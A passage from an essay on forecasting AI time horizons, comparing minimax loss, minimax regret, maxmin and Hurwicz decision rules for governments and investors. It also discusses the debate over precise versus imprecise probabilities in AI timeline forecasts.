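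If the work-week horizon that Faisal reported in November means 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would reach about 50 hours by the end of December, roughly the 90th percentile. The January forecast was probably too low, but even a calibrated forecaster should see results that high in one of every five to ten forecasts. On these figures, the January forecast may end up closer to the outcome than the March guess, although Cotra made that guess on the condition that METR could still measure horizons on similar tasks.

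We can compare this with what a robust forecaster might have published in January. Suppose their ambiguity set had two trends, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The long-run trend rises from 5 hours to about 18 by the end of the year, and a faster one, which doubles every four months, reaches 40. The minimax-regret distribution is then an equal mixture of the two. The table gives the logarithmic penalty for each forecast, per doubling, using a normal curve fitted to Cotra's percentiles.

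| Forecast made in January 2026 | Result: 24 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend alone | 0.57 | 2.88 | 12.5 |
| Faster trend alone | 1.31 | 0.23 | 3.72 |
| Equal mixture | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.41 |
| Cotra's percentiles | 0.74 | 1.13 | 3.75 |

The mixture can be scored on any result. If the result is 40 hours, it scores much better than the long-run trend and somewhat better than Cotra's forecast, but worse than the faster trend alone. Its score is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, worse than that of the better of its two trends. This limit is of little use if the result is 100 hours, because both trends score badly and the mixture scores worse than Cotra's single curve.

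A worst-case report from the same two trends would have given at most a 50% probability of reaching 40 hours. Neither reaching 40 hours nor falling short would contradict that. Reaching 100 hours would be strong evidence that the set was too narrow, because the largest probability in the set for that result is 0.4%. A worst-case report can therefore fail on a single event, but only if the forecaster has nearly ruled that event out. Adding a third, much faster trend would have made the report less likely to fail in this way, but also harder to test.

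Calculating any of these penalties requires knowing what the horizon was. Cotra's forecast put about three-quarters of the probability above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement on the old suite. The November result comes from the new suite, whose tests of judgement include scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that AI systems did worse than people at this. The January forecast did not specify whether such tasks should count.

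Even once the task suite is fixed, the measured result can be far from the true figure. If the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, applied to a 40-hour result, the true figure could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. These are about the 29th and 99th percentiles of Cotra's forecast. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites gain longer tasks. This is sensible for understanding capability, but it doesn't provide the single number required to score a forecast.

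METR also warns on its time-horizons page that it may measure a system long after release, or never. A forecast about the end of 2026 might therefore not be scored until well into 2027, and METR might never measure the system that would have settled it.

Task length is also harder to define at higher thresholds. Cotra notes that people can usually split a month-long software project into pieces, so an AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a large team would take, instead of one person. The two times are similar for tasks in the old suite but could differ enormously for a year-long project. A forecaster who publishes a probability for such a threshold today should say which time it refers to, because the people who later score it may use the other.

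## Which report serves which decision?

Moss's three growing trend families put the probability that the longest 50% horizon passes one month by 30 June 2028 at between 24% and 94%. Suppose a government has to decide now whether to have safeguards ready by then. Preparing costs c, whatever happens. If the government waits and the horizon passes a month in time, it loses L. With a known crossing probability p, the expected loss from waiting would be pL, so the government should prepare whenever

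c/L < p

The range alone is enough to decide some cases. If preparing costs less than 24% of the loss, it is worthwhile under all three families, and if it costs more than 94%, it is worthwhile under none. Between those figures, the answer depends on the family, and the government needs a criterion.

### Prepare or wait

The minimax loss rule chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. The expected loss from preparing is c under every family, and the expected loss from waiting is at most 0.94L, which it reaches under the quadratic family. Under this rule, the government therefore prepares when c/L is below 0.94.

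Minimax regret compares the worst shortfalls. The regret from preparing is largest under the exponential family, where waiting would have cost only 0.24L. The regret from waiting is largest under the quadratic family. Preparing has the smaller worst regret when

c − 0.24L < 0.94L − c

which means that c/L is below (0.24 + 0.94)/2, or 0.59. If L is 100 and c is 70, minimax loss prepares, because 70 is less than 94. Minimax regret waits, because preparing could turn out to be 46 worse than waiting, while waiting could be only 24 worse than preparing.

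The cut-off of 0.59 is also the minimax-regret forecast under the quadratic rule. A user who treats the published 59% as an ordinary probability and compares it with c/L will make the minimax-regret choice at every cost ratio, even without seeing the range.

This convenient result depends on there being only two actions. Suppose the government can fund a fraction x of the programme, which costs xc and averts the same fraction of the loss. If c is 50 and L is 100, a user who trusts the 59% funds everything and has a worst regret of 26. The minimax-regret choice is

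x = (p_U − c/L) / (p_U − p_L)

or 63% of the programme, with a worst regret of 16. For a range of 49% to 69%, which has the same midpoint, it would be 95% of the programme. The midpoint is no longer enough, because the right amount of preparation depends on the width of the range.

### A planner and an investor

The investor in data centres fears a late crossing instead. Suppose the investor loses L if the horizon has not passed a month by the deadline, and can hedge against this for c, perhaps by selling some computing capacity in advance. These values of c and L need not equal the government's. Without the hedge, the expected loss is (1 − p)L, which is at most 0.76L, so a minimax-loss investor hedges when c/L is below 0.76.

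Now suppose a forecaster publishes one probability and both users treat it as the true one.

| Basis for the decision | Government prepares if c/L is below | Investor hedges if c/L is below | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast of 94% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Published forecast of 59% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Published forecast of 24% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Minimax loss over the range | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.70 |

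If both users act on a single probability q, their cut-offs are q and 1 − q, which add up to 1. The minimax-loss cut-offs add up to 1.70, and the excess over 1 is the width of the range. So unless the range has no width, the two users cannot both make their minimax-loss choices at every cost ratio from a single probability. For example, if a forecaster publishes 94% to protect the government, the investor's cut-off is 6%, and the investor would turn down a hedge costing a tenth of the loss.

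Users who minimise regret don't have this conflict. The investor's minimax-regret cut-off is 0.41, the midpoint of 0.06 and 0.76, and a published forecast of 59% implies the same cut-off.

### Maxmin expected utility

The government and the investor are following a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. It is minimax loss with utility in place of loss, so they choose the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest.

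In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which preferences this rule describes. Under the independence condition of ordinary expected-utility theory, someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when C is a sure outcome. They added that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn with an unknown proportion of red and black balls, for example, people like a bet on red as much as a bet on black. But tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so an ambiguity-averse person may prefer that to either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions, and some more technical ones, exactly when the person chooses as if by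 maxmin over some set of distributions.

The set in their theorem comes from the person's choices. A government that acts on 94% may have evidence for a fast trend, or it may be very cautious, and we can't tell which from its choices alone. A forecaster's set is supposed to describe only the evidence. If the forecaster widens the set out of caution and the user then applies maxmin, the user ends up more cautious than either of them intended.

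### Does acting require one probability?

A Bayesian would object that the government still acts on a single probability in each decision. If it prepares at a cost ratio of 0.9, it acts as though the probability of a crossing were above 90%. If it also hedges against late arrival at a ratio of 0.7, it acts as though that probability were below 30%. These beliefs are inconsistent, and acting on both can be expensive.

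Suppose the government would lose 100 from an unprepared crossing, and 100 in tax revenue if there is no crossing by the same date. Preparing costs 80, and hedging against the lost revenue costs 70. If the government uses minimax loss to make each decision separately, it will buy both for a total of 150. But if it did nothing, exactly one of the two losses would happen, so it would lose only 100.

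Defenders of maxmin can answer that the rule applies to both decisions taken together. The worst expected cost is 156 for preparing alone, 164 for hedging alone, 150 for doing both and 100 for doing neither, so doing neither is the maxmin choice. This answers the theoretical objection, but applying the rule this way is a serious practical problem for a government in which one ministry pays for safeguards and another is responsible for tax revenue.

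In the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, Lifland gives a more everyday version of the Bayesian argument. Law school has a high upfront cost and pays off over a career, so it makes less sense if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming soon. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is implicitly assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids costly commitments because the future is uncertain is implicitly assuming that it may be near. Lifland would rather state the guess, for example a 10% chance that AGI arrives during law school, and use it to decide.

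This is a good argument for considering the question, but a weaker one for settling on a single number. If law school is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 30%, enrolling shows only that the student believes it is below 30%. A student who thinks it is between 5% and 20% can reasonably enrol without choosing a number in that range.

The more damaging objection is that maxmin gives too much weight to the worst member of the set. A minimax-loss government would spend 93 to avert a loss of 100, even though the exponential trend, which has fitted METR's data for years, gives that loss a 24% chance. Adding the saturating family to the set raises the investor's cut-off from 0.76 to 1.00. The investor would then pay 99 for certain to avoid a possible loss of 100, because of a curve that Moss included largely out of curiosity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*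 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, raises the same worry about arguments for preparing early. It notes that, taken to extremes, such arguments can justify almost any precautionary spending, since somebody can always point to a catastrophic tail risk.

### When evidence arrives

New information can make a minimax forecast conflict with an earlier plan, and the same kind of conflict can cost a maxmin bettor money. In Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, such a bettor prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow".

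Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow before the bettor settles on a bet. Both bets win if it is yellow, so the choice between them matters only if it isn't. In that case, with b black balls in the urn, the chance of red is 30/(30 + b), which is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the bettor now prefers red. A bettor who starts with "red or yellow" will therefore pay a small fee to swap it for "black or yellow", and then pay again to swap back if the ball isn't yellow. Whatever the colour, they end up worse off than if they had kept the first bet.

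One reply is that the bettor could choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, but they would then hold a bet on black at a moment when they would prefer red. Another is that they could look ahead, see that they will want to swap back, and refuse to pay the first fee. This avoids the certain loss but means giving up the bet they like best.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a third solution, which keeps choices consistent by using only sets that contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with another member's probabilities after it. But in the urn, such a set allows the chance of red to be anywhere from 1/9 to 1, even though everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. For trend families, it would add combinations such as quadratic growth until the end of 2027 and saturation afterward, even if nobody finds them plausible.

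A maxmin planner can also learn too slowly. Suppose 2027 ends without a crossing. Under the quadratic family, the probability of a crossing by then was 62%, by the same normal approximation that produced the 24% and the 94%. The family's probability of a crossing by the end of June 2028 now falls from 94% to 84%, and so does the worst case. The average over the three growing families, weighted equally at the start, falls further, from 68% to 50%, because Bayes' rule also shifts weight away from the families that predicted badly, which maxmin can't do because it assigns no weights.

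One remedy is to drop any family whose past predictions were much worse than the best family's. The quadratic family gave "no crossing in 2027" a probability of 38%, the power law 54% and the exponential 99%. If the planner drops families that gave less than half the best probability, the quadratic goes and the worst case falls to 74%. If the cut-off is a third, the quadratic stays. The planner has to choose the cut-off before seeing the result, to avoid the temptation to pick one that gives a convenient answer.

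### Between the best and worst cases

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker could weight the worst case by a number α and the best case by 1 − α. Applied to the expected loss from waiting, this gives

prepare if c/L < 0.94α + 0.24(1 − α)

With α = 1 this rule is minimax loss, and with α = 0 the government prepares only if that is worthwhile under every family. With α = ½ the cut-off is the midpoint, 0.59, so between these two actions the rule makes the same choice as minimax regret. The investor's cut-off is 0.76α + 0.06(1 − α). The two cut-offs add to 1 only when α = ½, so for any other shared value of α a single published number still can't serve both users.

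Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst cases, so the power law's 86% has no effect on the decision. Ellsberg's rule takes it into account by replacing the best case with a best guess. If the best guess is the equal-weight average, 68%, and it gets the same weight as the worst case, the government prepares when c/L is below 0.81 and the investor hedges when it is below 0.54. This rule seems to better describe a cautious planner who also has an opinion about the trend, but it requires the forecaster to supply both a range and a single distribution.

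### The dispute over precise timelines

People who work on AI timelines disagree about whether forecasters should give a range at all. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, defends forecasts that are numerical but imprecise, such as a probability of 10% to 40%. A forecaster may have some reasons to favour a number near 40% and others to favour one near 10%, and be unable to say which reasons are stronger or whether they are equally strong. Averaging 10% and 40% to get 25% assumes that the reasons are equally strong. DiGiovanni argues that the average also loses information, because readers no longer know that the balance of reasons was unclear.

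A forecast can be wide without being imprecise. A forecaster can spread the probability of AGI's arrival over fifty years and still give an exact median, and the argument about 10% and 40% applies to that median too.

DiGiovanni answers the objection that 10% and 40% are as arbitrary as 25% by separating two kinds of arbitrariness. Forecasters set probabilities by applying vague principles, such as fit with the evidence, Occam's razor and deference to others, so turning them into numbers is always somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a number that the principles don't support is a different and worse fault. DiGiovanni also thinks that the principles can rule out a great deal, so forecasters don't end up saying "0 to 100%" about everything. The distinction is reasonable but hard for readers to check. They can trace Moss's 24% and 94% to particular curves, but they can't tell whether a range based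 on judgement should have begun at 10% or 15%, and a maxmin user's decision may depend on it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defend precise distributions on practical grounds. Writing for the AI Futures Project, they say that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. They agree with titotal's advice to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but Lifland finds it hard to interpret without probabilities. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which would give it a 1% chance in the next ten. It could also mean giving at least a little weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies, which would justify very different plans.

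This is a strong reply to someone who refuses to give numbers, but DiGiovanni gives them. A better argument for precision is that a user with a cost ratio of 0.3 can't decide what to do from a range of 10% to 40%. Under a rule called maximality, which often accompanies imprecise probabilities, an action is acceptable unless some other action is better under every member of the set. The government may then either prepare or wait at any cost ratio between 0.24 and 0.94. A critic quoted by DiGiovanni complains that under this rule "basically everything becomes permissible". DiGiovanni answers that people can still rule out obviously evil acts on other moral grounds, but that doesn't help a finance ministry choose between two reasonable budgets.

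Precise forecasts have a drawback too, because revising the model can change the decision. After the corrections that titotal and Peter Johnson prompted, Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A government with a cost ratio of 0.4 would have prepared on the first figure and waited on the second, although the change came mostly from repairs to the model rather than news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, within about three months. A moving median isn't a mistake in itself, since forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a range covering several versions of the model would have shown readers how much depended on the choice of model.

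The two sides differ less in practice than in principle. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. The *AI 2027* team wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. Publishing several trend families separately follows the same reasoning, and each family can be as precise as its author likes.

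### How institutions plan

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around a point estimate. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments likewise shouldn't wait for experts to agree on AGI, because the disagreement may last until events settle it.

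They recommend different policies for different kinds of loss. Security policy should be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to evaluate it before they are needed. This is close to minimax loss for a user who fears an early crossing. Support for research and talent should continue whatever the timeline. Governments can adjust policies for workers as job losses appear, although they need years to build the systems that would deliver the help.

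Sarma and colleagues also prioritise investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. In the preparation problem, these are the programmes that cost less than 24% of the loss. But the saturating family gives almost no chance of a crossing, so preparation is worthwhile under that family only if its other benefits cover its whole cost. Sarma and colleagues argue that evaluation and monitoring have lasting value whichever timeline is right. This is plausible for a small team of experts but much less so for an emergency programme.

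They want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. But they warn against automatic tripwires, because people dispute the significance of each threshold when AI crosses it, and past milestones have not led to dramatic changes in policy. A government that reassesses without committing to a response stays flexible, but it risks the reversals in the urn example. It could reduce the reversals by deciding in advance how it will revise its set of trends, even if it leaves the response open.

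The UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks to the country, limits pessimism in another way. It describes each risk by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that remains plausible after planners set aside highly unlikely variations. It also rates each scenario's likelihood and impact, so readers can see that a severe scenario may be improbable.

A reasonable worst case is a bad outcome, whereas a worst-case report is an average under a bad distribution. In the invented example where the horizon centres on 32 hours, a planner who ignores the longest 5% of possible horizons would prepare for one of 100 hours, and a planner who ignores only the longest 1% would prepare for 160. Both figures assume that the normal distribution is right.

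A forecaster could apply the same idea to families of trends by removing any below some standard of plausibility. Removing the saturating family would bring the investor's cut-off back from 1.00 to 0.76 and leave the government's at 0.94. But a small difference in plausibility could then decide whether a family is ignored or counted in full, so much of the argument about which criterion to use would become an argument about where to set the standard.

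### Who should choose the loss?

The user should choose the loss, because the user will bear it. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept the same forecasts can still reach different decisions. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently. A forecaster who publishes only the 94% figure has already adopted the official's weighting, and most readers won't notice.

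The forecaster should choose the set, since judging which trends the evidence supports is their job. A user who can change both the set and the loss can justify almost any decision by deleting one family. Users may reasonably disagree with the forecaster about a family, but they should say so openly rather than adjust their losses to compensate.

This division of labour works only if the user's decision depends on what is being forecast. Sempere (2023) remarked in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasting questions about AI had rarely been connected to specific decisions. This was odd because modern forecasting research began as an attempt to make US intelligence reports more useful to the people who acted on them. Sempere found it more valuable for forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report containing predictions than to publish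 predictions alone.

A forecaster can also ask which actions the user is considering. In the preparation problem, preparing changes the loss but not the chance of a crossing. A government policy such as an export control or a limit on training runs may change the trend, so each family then needs one crossing probability with the policy and another without it. Sarma and colleagues suspect that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome.

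When a single client has stated c and L, the forecaster can do the full calculation and recommend an action. A public forecast has many users with unknown losses, so the forecaster does better to publish break-even points. In the preparation problem, the break-even cost ratio under each trend is that trend's crossing probability, so a forecaster who lists each trend with its crossing probability has already supplied the break-even points.
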